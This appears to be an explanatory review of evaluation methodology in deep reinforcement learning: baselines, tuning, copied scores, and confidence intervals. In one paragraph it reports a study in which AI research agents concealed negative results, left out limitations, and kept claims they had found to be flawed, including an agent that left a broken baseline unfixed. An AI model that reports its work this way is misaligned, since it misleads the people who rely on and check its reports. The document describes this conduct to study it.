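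McGreivy and Hakim looked for selective reporting more directly in a neighbouring field, reviewing papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than conventional numerical software does. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim also found six papers that gave running times for some equations but not for others, and two that highlighted only the equation on which their method did best. Both practices closely resemble choosing which tasks to show in a benchmark table.

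McGreivy and Hakim examined two groups of papers. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat conventional software on speed or cost, 61 (80%) said so in the abstract. The second group was a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than conventional software on the problems studied. Only 5 of these (8%) mentioned the comparison in the abstract, and 7 mentioned it anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim conclude that authors almost always highlight a favourable result and rarely report an unfavourable one.

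The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two groups were not chosen in the same way. Only papers that compared speed could enter the first group, so papers that did not mention it were excluded. Among papers that compared speed, a similar share put the comparison in the abstract, 61 of 76 in the first group and 5 of 7 in the second. The case therefore rests on the 53 papers in the second group that did not mention speed. Some researchers may have left it out to hide a weakness, while others may have thought the weakness too well known to mention. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence, not proof. They attribute the pattern to both good intentions and bad incentives, since researchers who look for uses of machine learning are less interested in reporting where it fails.

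### AI research agents

AI agents can now carry out a research project from the first idea to the written report, and they keep records that an audit of human papers lacks. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of language model and agent software on 100 tasks drawn from published science, then compared the reports from all 800 attempts with the code, logs and data. In 78.1% of the attempts, the agent overclaimed and concealed negative results. In 62.2%, it left out critical limitations. The most common failure, at 82.5%, was that the agent found a serious problem while reviewing its own work but still reported the original conclusion. One agent noticed that its baseline was broken, did not make the one-line repair, and opened its abstract with the claim that depended on that baseline.

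An AI judge assigned these labels. On 50 attempts that human experts had also labelled, about 85% of the failures the judge flagged were ones the experts had flagged too. The tasks come from seven sciences and are not reinforcement learning benchmarks. The study has no human comparison group, so it does not show whether agents conceal negative results more often than people do.

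## When does the improvement come from a weak baseline?

A reported gain is the difference between the new method's score and the baseline's, so a baseline that scores lower than it could inflates the gain. Researchers can unintentionally weaken a baseline by tuning it less than their own method, implementing it poorly, copying its score from a paper that used different data or a different test procedure, or keeping components that newer methods have replaced. Extra runs do not fix these problems, because running a poorly tuned baseline more times only gives a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

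### Settings chosen for another purpose

Every deep reinforcement learning algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose before training. Examples are the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the network, and the number of layers. Tuning them means trying several values and keeping the best.

Tomilin and colleagues show how much one hyperparameter can matter. Three of the safe reinforcement learning methods in their CRAX benchmark, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O, build on PPO and use its clip setting, which limits how far one update can move the policy. The main results use a clip of 0.3, from a set of defaults that other researchers had tuned for locomotion without safety limits. They also tried smaller values on three tasks, with three runs each. A fourth method, FOCOPS, has no clip setting.

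| Task | PPOLag, clip 0.3 → 0.1 | PPOPID, clip 0.3 → 0.1 | P3O, clip 0.3 → 0.1 | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 → 37.2 | 34.0 → 37.3 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 → 81.2 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 → 108.7 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 112.9 |

At 0.3, FOCOPS leads on all three tasks. At 0.1, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all pass it on Point Goal and Point Push, and P3O also passes it on Reacher Reach. The Point Goal differences are tiny, but the jump on Point Push is far too large to be due to chance. However, an agent counts as safe only if its cost stays below 25. On Point Push, PPOLag stayed within that limit at 24.9, but PPOPID and P3O ended at 25.1 and 25.9.

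Tomilin and colleagues report the sweep, and none of these four methods is their own. But if another group proposed a method that scored 60 on Point Push, it would beat all four baselines by about ten points or more at their default settings and trail three of them by more than 20 points after retuning.

A dispute over Atari 100k concerned the same issue. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns a model of a game and practises inside it. They reported that after 100,000 steps it beat the best agents without such a model on most games, on some by more than a factor of ten. One of those agents was Rainbow, which was designed for training about 500 times as long, though Kaiser and colleagues had tried to tune it for 100,000 steps.

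Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) replied in *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* with a more thoroughly retuned Rainbow. It learned from stored experience after every step instead of every fourth, used the next 20 rewards instead of 3 in its learning targets, and had a smaller network. Agarwal and colleagues later trained this agent, DER, 100 times per game. DER had a higher median normalised score than SimPLe (0.161 against 0.144) but a lower mean (0.285 against 0.443).

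These numbers weaken the original conclusion that agents without a learned model were far behind at this training length. Much of that gap came from Rainbow's settings. The numbers do not show that DER is the better agent, because its median lead of 0.017 is smaller than the 0.03 bias that Agarwal and colleagues found in another agent's five-run median, and SimPLe still has the higher mean.

### Tuning and reporting on the same runs

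Tuning can also mislead when a group reports the same runs it used to choose the settings. Suppose researchers try 20 equally good settings of a new method with four runs each. The best of the 20 averages will be about 0.93 standard deviations of a single run above the true mean by luck alone, or 4.7 points if that standard deviation is 5 points. A baseline run at one fixed setting gets no such gain, and one tried at five settings gains about 2.9 points.

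The remedy is to retrain the chosen setting with new seeds and report only those runs, because any real advantage will carry over to them but the luck that helped the setting win will not.

Tarasov and colleagues did this for ReBRAC, an offline method. They tuned it on four runs per setting and reported the averages of ten new runs. They tuned two baselines, IQL and TD3+BC, by the same protocol. ReBRAC extends TD3+BC, a deliberately simple algorithm that penalizes straying from the recorded actions.

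The experiment shows how much of ReBRAC's lead depends on the tuning of its baseline. The scores below are averages over four new runs per dataset.

| Task group | TD3+BC, original settings | TD3+BC, tuned | ReBRAC | Share of the gap that tuning closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 63.4 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 49% |
| AntMaze | 18.5 | 27.9 | 75.3 | 17% |
| Adroit (a simulated robot hand) | 52.3 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 21% |

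On MuJoCo, a comparison with the untuned baseline would have doubled the apparent gain. On AntMaze most of the gain survives tuning.

Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes the bias from selecting lucky runs, but it doesn't correct for unequal tuning. On the 18 MuJoCo datasets, Tarasov and colleagues spent 1,440 tuning runs each on ReBRAC and IQL, or 20 settings per dataset, and 360 on TD3+BC, or five settings per dataset. TD3+BC got fewer because it has one penalty weight to tune, while ReBRAC has two. On AntMaze they also adjusted ReBRAC's learning rates, but left all except IQL's two main parameters at their defaults. A wider search may find a setting that is truly better, and new seeds will confirm that advantage without showing whether it came from the method or the extra tuning.

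### How sensitive are the algorithms?

Giving every method identical settings can still favor one of them. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah with two sizes of policy network, using the same size for both methods each time. With the small network, PPO scored 2,201 and DDPG 4,198. With the large one, PPO fell to −1,180 and DDPG rose to 5,579, so DDPG's lead grew from about 2,000 points to nearly 6,800. The larger network made each PPO update change the policy about 33 times as much, by a standard measure of policy difference. Henderson and colleagues suggest that PPO would need a different clipping parameter or learning rate to compensate.

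Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found similar conflicts among three offline methods on MuJoCo tasks. Rescaling the rewards in the dataset lowered the scores of CRR and CQL by about 8%, but IQL scored 17% lower without it. A lower learning rate for the policy helped CRR and CQL but reduced IQL's score by 14%.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to put a number on this dependence. Let s(m, h) be the normalised score on task m with settings h, and M the number of tasks. Then

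sensitivity = (1/M) Σ_m max_h s(m, h) − max_h (1/M) Σ_m s(m, h)

The first term is the average score when researchers choose the best settings for each task separately, and the second is the average when they must use the same settings for every task. For example, suppose one setting scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. Tuning each task separately gives an average of 0.85, while using either setting for both tasks gives 0.60, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

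Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO variants that use different kinds of normalisation. They found that several variants scored higher than plain PPO but were also more sensitive to their hyperparameters, and concluded that some reported improvements may come from a greater reliance on tuning. Readers cannot see this reliance in a table that shows only each method's tuned score.

The sensitivity measure can miss a weak baseline when a method is easy to tune but was not tuned. In the CRAX sweep, a clip of 0.1 was the best of the three values tested for all three PPO-based methods on all three tasks. Because this one value works as well as tuning the clip separately for each task, the formula gives a sensitivity of zero. Yet PPOLag loses more than two thirds of its reward on Point Push if researchers leave the clip at 0.3.

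Hyperparameter settings may also fail to carry over from one experiment to the next. In *On the Consistency of Hyper-parameter Selection in Value-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) tested DER and a version of DrQ on Atari, and found that some settings transfer well across games, agents and training lengths while others need retuning. A baseline may therefore be poorly tuned if its settings come from a paper with a different training length.

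Another approach is to show how the score depends on the tuning budget. Tarasov and colleagues report the score a group can expect if it tries a given number of randomly chosen settings and keeps the best.

| Task group | Method | 1 setting | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | IQL | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Adroit | IQL | 53.1 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
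| | ReBRAC | 44.1 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 29.8 | 38.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| | ReBRAC | 67.9 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 79.9 |

With a single try, IQL leads on MuJoCo and Adroit. ReBRAC leads on both from three tries on, and on AntMaze at every budget. The curves depend on which candidate values the researchers listed for each method, and a list with many bad values would lower a method's curve at small budgets. The curves also come from the four tuning runs, so they contain some of the selection luck described above.

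### The same algorithm in different code

Two implementations of the same algorithm can produce very different scores. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO and DDPG from several public codebases with the same network size and hyperparameters, and reported each score as an average over five runs with its standard error.

| Algorithm | Codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
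| TRPO | rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

On HalfCheetah, TRPO scores more than nine times as much with the original code as with OpenAI Baselines, and DDPG's best codebase scores 2.7 times as much as its worst. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these two gaps, since Welch's t is about 5.9 for the first and 3.7 for the second, and 2.4 is enough for significance. Some of the smaller gaps, such as the one between the two weaker TRPO codebases, could be noise. The three DDPG codebases ranked in the same order in a second set of experiments, on the network that estimates future reward, scoring 4,197, 1,717 and 1,095.

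If a new method scored 1,000 on HalfCheetah, its author could report nearly five times TRPO's score by using the OpenAI Baselines implementation, even though the original TRPO code scores almost twice as high as the new method. On Hopper, however, OpenAI Baselines has the highest TRPO score of the three implementations, so a researcher who checked the code only on that task would find nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues advise researchers to confirm that a baseline matches the original code's results before comparing anything with it.

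Two papers by largely the same group show that the problem did not end with these early codebases. On the twelve Adroit datasets, Tarasov and colleagues report averages of 10.4 for TD3+BC and 59.4 for ReBRAC in the CORL library, while the ReBRAC paper gives 49.9 and 58.6. The gap is 49 points in the first and under nine in the second, and nearly all of that difference comes from the TD3+BC score. Tuning explains little of it, because the ReBRAC paper's version of TD3+BC already scored 52.3 with the original settings. The two implementations probably differ in some detail that matters on these tasks. Tarasov and colleagues also mention in CORL that settings taken from code written in the JAX framework sometimes did much worse in PyTorch.

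### Old components

A well-implemented, carefully tuned baseline can still lack improvements that have since become standard. The original DQN, for instance, used RMSProp as its optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the network), while Rainbow and many later agents use the newer Adam. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) trained DQN with both and found that Adam with a squared-error loss gave clearly better results on Atari than the original optimiser and loss. If a paper compares an agent that uses Adam with the original DQN, some of the gain comes from the optimiser.

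TD3+BC has been a standard baseline in offline reinforcement learning since 2021. Tarasov and colleagues list five design choices that newer methods had adopted without presenting them as their main idea. These include deeper networks and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable. TD3+BC used none of them. On AntMaze, one extra layer raised its score from 18.5 to 44.1, and layer normalisation alone raised it to 35.6. The changes do not simply add up, though. Larger training batches, which help ReBRAC on MuJoCo, cut TD3+BC's score there from 63.4 to 14.4.

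Kang and colleagues modernised two older algorithms, CRR and CQL, in a similar way and compared them with the newer IQL. Summed over nine MuJoCo datasets, with three runs each, CRR's score rose from 525.2 to 702.3 and CQL's from 698.5 to 731.9. Both ended up above IQL's 692.4. For CRR, the most important changes were layer normalisation and a second value network to prevent overestimates. The team found no settings for IQL that beat its official ones.

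CRR improves by a large margin, about 20 points per dataset. The improved CRR leads IQL by only 1.1 points per dataset, too little to rank the two with three runs each. Kang and colleagues also overstate their results when they call the new variants state-of-the-art on D4RL. In their results for the six AntMaze tasks, IQL totals 384.0, against 89.0 for the improved CQL and 41.9 for the improved CRR.

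### Copied scores

The published total for CQL on the same six tasks is 303.6, far above that 89.0. Kang and colleagues could not reproduce the published total, although they followed the official code and settings and searched carefully for better ones. In CORL, Tarasov and colleagues also found that CQL's published settings did worse than claimed on most tasks. After a lot of tuning, including a much deeper value network for AntMaze, they reached a total of 304.3.

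| AntMaze task | Published score | Kang and colleagues | CORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 74.0 | 47.0 | 92.8 |
| umaze-diverse | 84.0 | 41.4 | 37.3 |
| medium-play | 61.2 | 0.3 | 65.8 |
| medium-diverse | 53.7 | 0.1 | 67.3 |
| large-play | 15.8 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| large-diverse | 14.9 | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Total | 303.6 | 89.0 | 304.3 |

The totals in the first and last columns match almost exactly, but individual rows differ by up to 47 points. The two columns also use different versions of the AntMaze datasets. Kang and colleagues list the published scores under the first version, v0, in which other researchers later found numerous problems. CORL uses the corrected version, v2.

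The ReBRAC paper and *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, which introduced PARS, both report AntMaze results on v2, but their six CQL scores are the same ones that Kang and colleagues list for v0. The scores therefore appear to have been carried over from paper to paper while the dataset version changed. The PARS team did guard against this problem for two other baselines, MSG and SAC-RND, by taking v2 scores from the ReBRAC paper because the original papers had used older versions.

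The choice of source for CQL's scores greatly changes individual comparisons. On umaze, PARS scores 93.8, which is 20 points above the copied CQL score but only one point above CORL's. On umaze-diverse, PARS leads CQL by 6 points with the copied score and by 53 with CORL's. The choice of source has little effect on the paper's broader claim, because CQL is not the strongest baseline on AntMaze.

Researchers have good reason to copy baseline scores, because re-running baselines takes a lot of computing. The MuJoCo and AntMaze comparisons in the ReBRAC paper took about 5,970 hours of computing, and about 5,070 of those hours (85%) went into tuning and running other groups' methods. Even so, Tarasov and colleagues copied CQL's scores, and they warn that copied methods might score lower under the ReBRAC paper's protocol.

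Shared numbers also keep papers comparable. If every group re-ran CQL, each paper would have its own CQL score, and readers could not easily use CQL to compare methods from different papers. CORL provides its results for reuse, to spare others the work of re-implementing and tuning.

A copied baseline score can be harder to beat than a re-run one, because the people who design an algorithm usually have the most experience with it and the most reason to tune it well. For example, the published CQL scores average 50.6 per AntMaze task, but those from Kang and colleagues' re-run average 14.8, so the same new method would show an improvement about 36 points larger per task against the re-run.

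Copying a baseline's published score is defensible when the copied score and the new one share the same data version, training length and rule for choosing the checkpoint, and when someone other than the algorithm's designers has reproduced the score. It is harder to defend when the gain is small or the claim rests on a single row of the table. Published scores are also not always available. When the PARS team tested agents after 300,000 further training steps in the simulator, it found few published scores for that number of steps and re-ran every baseline, mostly with the official code. A group that can't re-run ten baselines can often re-run the strongest one, ideally chosen before any results are in.

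## What do confidence intervals change, and where do they fail?

A confidence interval puts a range around a reported score, showing how much the score might change with a new set of runs. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. A lead that looks clear in a table of means may be compatible with no lead once intervals are added. The range reflects only chance, though, so readers cannot use it to detect a badly tuned baseline.

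### What can follow the ± sign

Adding runs makes the standard deviation, s, more accurate but not smaller, while the standard error, s/√n for n runs, shrinks as n grows. A 95% confidence interval multiplies the standard error by a factor t:

mean ± t · s/√n

The factor comes from Student's t-distribution. It is 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) instead uses 1.96, which is accurate only with many runs.

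The choice of error bar can change how a row looks. In the offline table by Zhou and colleagues, the baseline CPI beats the new method CQ2L on hopper-medium. The paper reports standard deviations over five runs, from which a reader can work out the other types of error bar.

| What follows the ± | CPI | CQ2L | Do the ranges overlap? | Share of such ranges that contain the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
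| Standard deviation | 98.5 ± 3.0 | 90.2 ± 6.1 | yes | 91% |
| Standard error | 98.5 ± 1.3 | 90.2 ± 2.7 | no | 63% |
| 95% interval, factor 1.96 | 98.5 ± 2.6 | 90.2 ± 5.3 | no, by 0.3 points | 88% |
| 95% interval, factor 2.78 | 98.5 ± 3.7 | 90.2 ± 7.6 | yes | 95% |

The last column assumes normally distributed scores. The 91% for the standard deviation applies only to five runs, and with 20 runs that range would almost always contain the true mean. The interval with the factor 1.96 contains the true mean less often than labeled, and with three runs it would do so only 81% of the time.

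Even a correct confidence interval doesn't describe what a single run will do. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with the algorithm DQN on Mountain Car, a small classic task in which a car must rock its way up a hill. The mean return was about −425, but most agents scored close to −450 and a smaller group close to −250. With enough runs, the interval around −425 becomes arbitrarily narrow, although few agents score near that value. They suggest a tolerance interval for readers who want to know what one training run may produce. This range contains a stated share of all runs, such as 90%, with a stated confidence, and it does not shrink to zero width as runs accumulate.

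### The stratified bootstrap

The t formula suits the mean of one task when scores are roughly normal. Aggregates such as the median or the interquartile mean (IQM) over a whole suite have no such simple formula. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap for them, a method that uses the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened. For an algorithm with N runs on each task, it works as follows:

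1. For each task separately, draw N runs at random from that task's N runs. Put each run back after drawing it, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the aggregate score from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions for aggregate scores.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

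Suppose an algorithm has three runs on each of two tasks, with normalised scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the first task and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on the second. The task means are 0.5 and 1.1, and the aggregate is their plain mean, 0.80. One round of the bootstrap might draw 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 on the first task and each run once on the second, giving task means of 0.4 and 1.1 and an aggregate of 0.75. Each task has 27 equally likely draws, so there are 729 combinations. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 729 aggregates give an interval from 0.65 to 0.95.

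Resampling runs within each task keeps the mix of tasks fixed, so the interval shows how scores might change with new runs on the same suite. Without that restriction, some rounds would contain more runs of the easy task than of the hard one, and the interval would also reflect the difference between tasks. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled both tasks and runs on the full Atari suite to see how scores might change with other games, and the intervals became much wider.

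For the six runs in the example, an interval based on the t-distribution would run from roughly 0.5 to 1.1, more than twice the width of the bootstrap interval. The bootstrap never draws a score outside the observed range. It also understates the spread of a mean, by 18% with three runs per task, 11% with five and 5% with ten.

With one task and three runs, a 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the median contains the true median only 75% of the time. Each resample draws three runs with replacement, so the chance that all three draws pick the lowest run is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. Because this is more than 2.5%, the lower end of the interval is the lowest run, and likewise the upper end is the highest run. The true median is outside that range whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time.

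*How Much, Then Where* (2026), which proposes a training method called FACTOR for agents that act over many turns, illustrates the limits of confidence intervals based on three training runs. It resamples the runs and then the test items within each run, because results from the same trained agent are not independent. The intervals for FACTOR's lead over its baseline exclude zero in all three environments. With three runs, however, an interval excludes zero more or less whenever FACTOR leads in all three, and a method no better than the baseline would lead in all three one time in eight. The paper describes the intervals' coverage as approximate and relies more on FACTOR's lead in all nine pairs of run and environment. If the pairs are independent, a method no better than the baseline would lead in all nine once in 512 experiments.

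The bootstrap also fails when all runs have the same outcome, because every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) avoids this for success rates by using the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. When all 50 of its runs succeed, the interval for the chance that a new run will succeed is 92.9% to 100%.

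### Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

In the last row of the hopper-medium table, the data show a difference between the two methods even though their 95% intervals overlap. The relevant interval is the one around the difference. CPI leads by 8.3 points, and the standard error of that lead is √(1.34² + 2.73²), or 3.04. With the factor from Welch's method, about 2.47 here, the 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.8 to 15.8 points, which excludes zero.

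Two confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the means exceeds the sum of their margins of error. This is too strict a test for a difference, because independent errors are rarely both large and in opposite directions, so the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. For two equally noisy methods with many runs, 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 3.9 times the standard error of each mean, while the 95% interval of the difference excludes zero at 2.8 times. If the methods were equally good, their 95% intervals would fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time. Bars that show one standard error make the test too lenient, since they would fail to overlap about 16% of the time for equally good methods.

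When separate confidence intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues compute an interval for the difference. With five runs per game on Atari 100k, their interval for the gain in median normalised score from DER to their variant of DrQ is 0.01 to 0.21, which supports an improvement of unknown size. The interval for the gain from DrQ to SPR is −0.09 to 0.18. That is compatible with a small loss or with a gain as large as many papers announce, so a reader cannot conclude either that SPR is better or that the two are equal.

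A confidence interval for a difference in performance can still mislead. Colas and colleagues computed one for two sets of five runs of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah. The interval was 259 to 1,564 points, although the true difference was zero.

Researchers can narrow the interval by pairing runs. If run 1 of method A and run 1 of method B share the same starting states and random events, some of the luck affects both and cancels in the difference. When both methods have standard deviation σ and their paired scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. With a single generator, two networks of different sizes draw different quantities of random numbers at the start, and the agents then begin in different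 states even though their seeds match.

*When Do Options Help?* (2026), a study of agents that learn reusable multi-step skills, pairs 350 seeds in every comparison on its small tasks and 50 in its neural-network experiments. Pairing helps little if the training software adds its own randomness, as in the DER runs whose scores hardly correlated when Agarwal and colleagues reused the seeds. It can then even widen the interval, because the t factor is 2.78 for five uncorrelated pairs, compared with 2.31 for two independent groups of five.

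### Published claims, re-examined

Agarwal and colleagues collected the individual runs behind published results on three benchmarks, often from the original authors, and computed confidence intervals for those results.

Two accepted improvements became doubtful when results on the full Atari suite (55 games, usually five runs per game) were compared using confidence intervals. The M-IQN paper claimed a higher median than Rainbow, but the two intervals overlap heavily. M-IQN had only three runs per game, and the comparison used a simplified Rainbow without three of the original's components. Researchers also generally regarded C51, which learns the whole distribution of future rewards, as substantially better than DQN, but its intervals overlap those of DQN trained with the newer optimiser Adam. Part of that change probably comes from the stronger baseline rather than from the intervals.

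Agarwal and colleagues compared nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Every algorithm except Dreamer had been presented as an improvement on at least one of the others. The researchers used 200,000 bootstrap resamples to estimate the probability that each algorithm would take each rank. Most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were supposed to beat, and most of the intervals for mean scores overlapped heavily. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many of the reported improvements were spurious.

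That conclusion is stronger than overlap alone can support, as they warn elsewhere in the paper. The intervals show that the published data did not establish the improvements. Some of the gains may be real but too small to detect with so few runs.

On Procgen's 16 games, with ten runs per game, the probability of improvement was only 50% to 70% for several claimed improvements. It was 40% to 50% for the claimed improvement of UCB-DrAC over PLR. UCB-DrAC chooses image distortions automatically to help agents generalise, while PLR replays the most useful training levels.

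These percentages measure how often a run of one method beats a run of the other, which readers can easily mistake for the chance that the claim is true. If a method's mean is half a standard deviation higher on every game, and scores are normally distributed, one of its runs beats a run of the baseline about 64% of the time. With enough runs, researchers could be nearly certain of that gain, and the probability of improvement would still be 64%. Under the same assumptions, values between 50% and 70% range from no gain to a gain of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The interval around the percentage shows whether the data rule out 50%. For UCB-DrAC, the estimate is at or below 50%, so the claim lacks support whatever the interval.

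### How many runs does an interval need?

A 95% confidence interval is useful only if it contains the true score about 95% of the time, and researchers disagree about how many runs that takes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 200 runs per game of DER. They drew 10,000 small sets of runs, computed a 95% interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the score from all 200 runs. With the stratified bootstrap, close to 95% did when each set had ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three. Of the bootstrap versions they compared, the one using plain percentiles worked best.

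They also reject yes-or-no significance tests because readers often misinterpret the results. Colas and colleagues, however, recommend tests. They prefer Welch's t-test to the bootstrap, advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs, and suggest a significance level stricter than 5%, because the tests they checked produced too many false positives.

Jordan and colleagues are more pessimistic than either group. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task, and checked the bootstrap intervals against it. They conclude that researchers should not rely on such intervals with fewer than 100 runs, although the caption to one of their plots puts the threshold at 50 when tasks are weighted equally. Identifying the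 best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more unless it dominated the others on every task.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Colas and colleagues | Jordan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does one algorithm score on a suite? | Do two algorithms differ on one task? | Which of eight algorithms is best? |
| Tasks | 26 Atari games | HalfCheetah | 14 small classic tasks |
| Summary | median, mean or IQM | mean | mean relative to the other algorithms |
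| Error rate allowed per interval | 5% | 5%, less with several comparisons | 5% divided by 112 |
| Runs for a dependable bootstrap | about 10 | 20 | 50 to 100 |

Much of the disagreement comes from these different questions. Agarwal et al. and Colas et al. nearly agree about single tasks. When Agarwal et al. computed separate intervals for each Atari game, they needed at least 20 to 30 runs per game, and for many games even 30 were too few. An aggregate needs fewer runs per game because it combines scores from many games, such as 260 scores from ten runs on each of 26 games, and their errors partly cancel.

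The dispute over tests is also narrower than it looks, because a 95% interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when a test built in the same way is significant at 5%. The interval shows the size of the gain too, but a reader who checks only whether it contains zero will make the same errors as with a test, including the false positives that worry Colas and colleagues.

Jordan and colleagues set a harder standard by requiring the intervals of all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, so they divide the 5% error rate by 8 × 14 = 112. This makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide as an ordinary one, and getting back to the ordinary width takes about 3.2 times as many runs. The ends of each interval also lie far out in the tails, which a handful of runs represents poorly. With 10,000 resamples, each end depends on the two or three most extreme resampled results.

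Their scoring also adds noise, because it divides each algorithm's result by the other algorithms' average performance, which is itself uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues instead use fixed human and random scores. One version also derives the task weights from the data, using a game like the one in Nash averaging. At 100 runs, this widens the average interval from 0.150 to 0.183, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. With few runs, such intervals are correct only because they are too wide to separate the algorithms.

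They count an algorithm as possibly the best if its confidence interval overlaps the leader's, which makes benchmarking appear to need more runs than it does. For two equally noisy algorithms, a confidence interval for the difference would detect the same gap with about half as many runs. Their estimate of 1,000 runs is therefore partly a result of the overlap rule, though even half that number is far more than most groups can run.

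The accuracy of an interval also depends on the task. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs fail badly on PuddleWorld, another small classic task. Ten runs will include no failure about 60% of the time, which makes the mean too high and the spread too small. Most of the intervals they tried then missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval. The more cautious Bernstein interval contained the true mean with ten runs, but it needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference that the bootstrap found with 30.

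The IQM avoids part of this difficulty by leaving out the lowest quarter of the runs. Patterson and colleagues consider this reasonable across a suite, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate. On a single task, it can discard the failures readers most need to know about. In their experiments, some DQN agents flew off the screen in Lunar Lander, and others learned to walk straight over the edge in Cliff World.

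Neither study settles the matter for a typical benchmark table. Agarwal and colleagues checked their method in detail on one algorithm and one suite of 26 games, so ten runs may not be enough on four or six simulated-robot tasks. Jordan and colleagues used algorithms and tasks much smaller than those in most current papers. But a claim that one method is the best of ten is closer to the question they asked, and needs more evidence than an interval for one method's score.

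Patterson and colleagues recommend computing confidence intervals with the bootstrap by default, and with the t-distribution when a plot of the scores looks roughly normal. They advise reporting the interval of the difference for each comparison, correcting for the number of comparisons, and keeping that number small by comparing only closely related methods. They call three or five runs risky in most cases. They write that a laboratory that can afford only one rat has to do different research, and they give the same advice to groups that cannot do enough runs.

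### What an interval leaves out

Patterson and colleagues also re-ran part of the 2018 comparison that introduced the algorithm SAC. On HalfCheetah, the original paper showed SAC far ahead of DDPG, with five runs of each and shading from the worst run to the best. Patterson and colleagues used 30 runs. Their SAC scored lower than in the original until they added an opening phase of 10,000 random actions, which was in the published code but not in the paper. Their average then matched the original, but their shaded area was still wider.

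That is partly to be expected, because the distance between the best and worst run grows as researchers add runs. If the scores are normal, it grows from about 2.3 standard deviations with five runs to about 4.1 with 30. Shading the range from worst to best therefore makes a small experiment look more reliable than a large one. Patterson and colleagues came closest to the original plot when they selected the best five of their 30 runs. But five runs picked at random would also tend to give a narrower band than all 30, so this does not show that the original authors selected theirs.

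The larger change came from the baseline. Patterson and colleagues found a possible bug in the software around DDPG that may have hurt its performance in the original comparison, and replaced its settings with tuned ones. When neither algorithm used the random opening phase, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. Narrower intervals in the original paper would not have revealed this.

### Intervals in current papers

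Nobody seems to have counted how many deep reinforcement learning papers from 2025 and 2026 report confidence intervals. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their environment, notes that many papers in its area still give only mean or median scores, although researchers widely cite Agarwal and colleagues.

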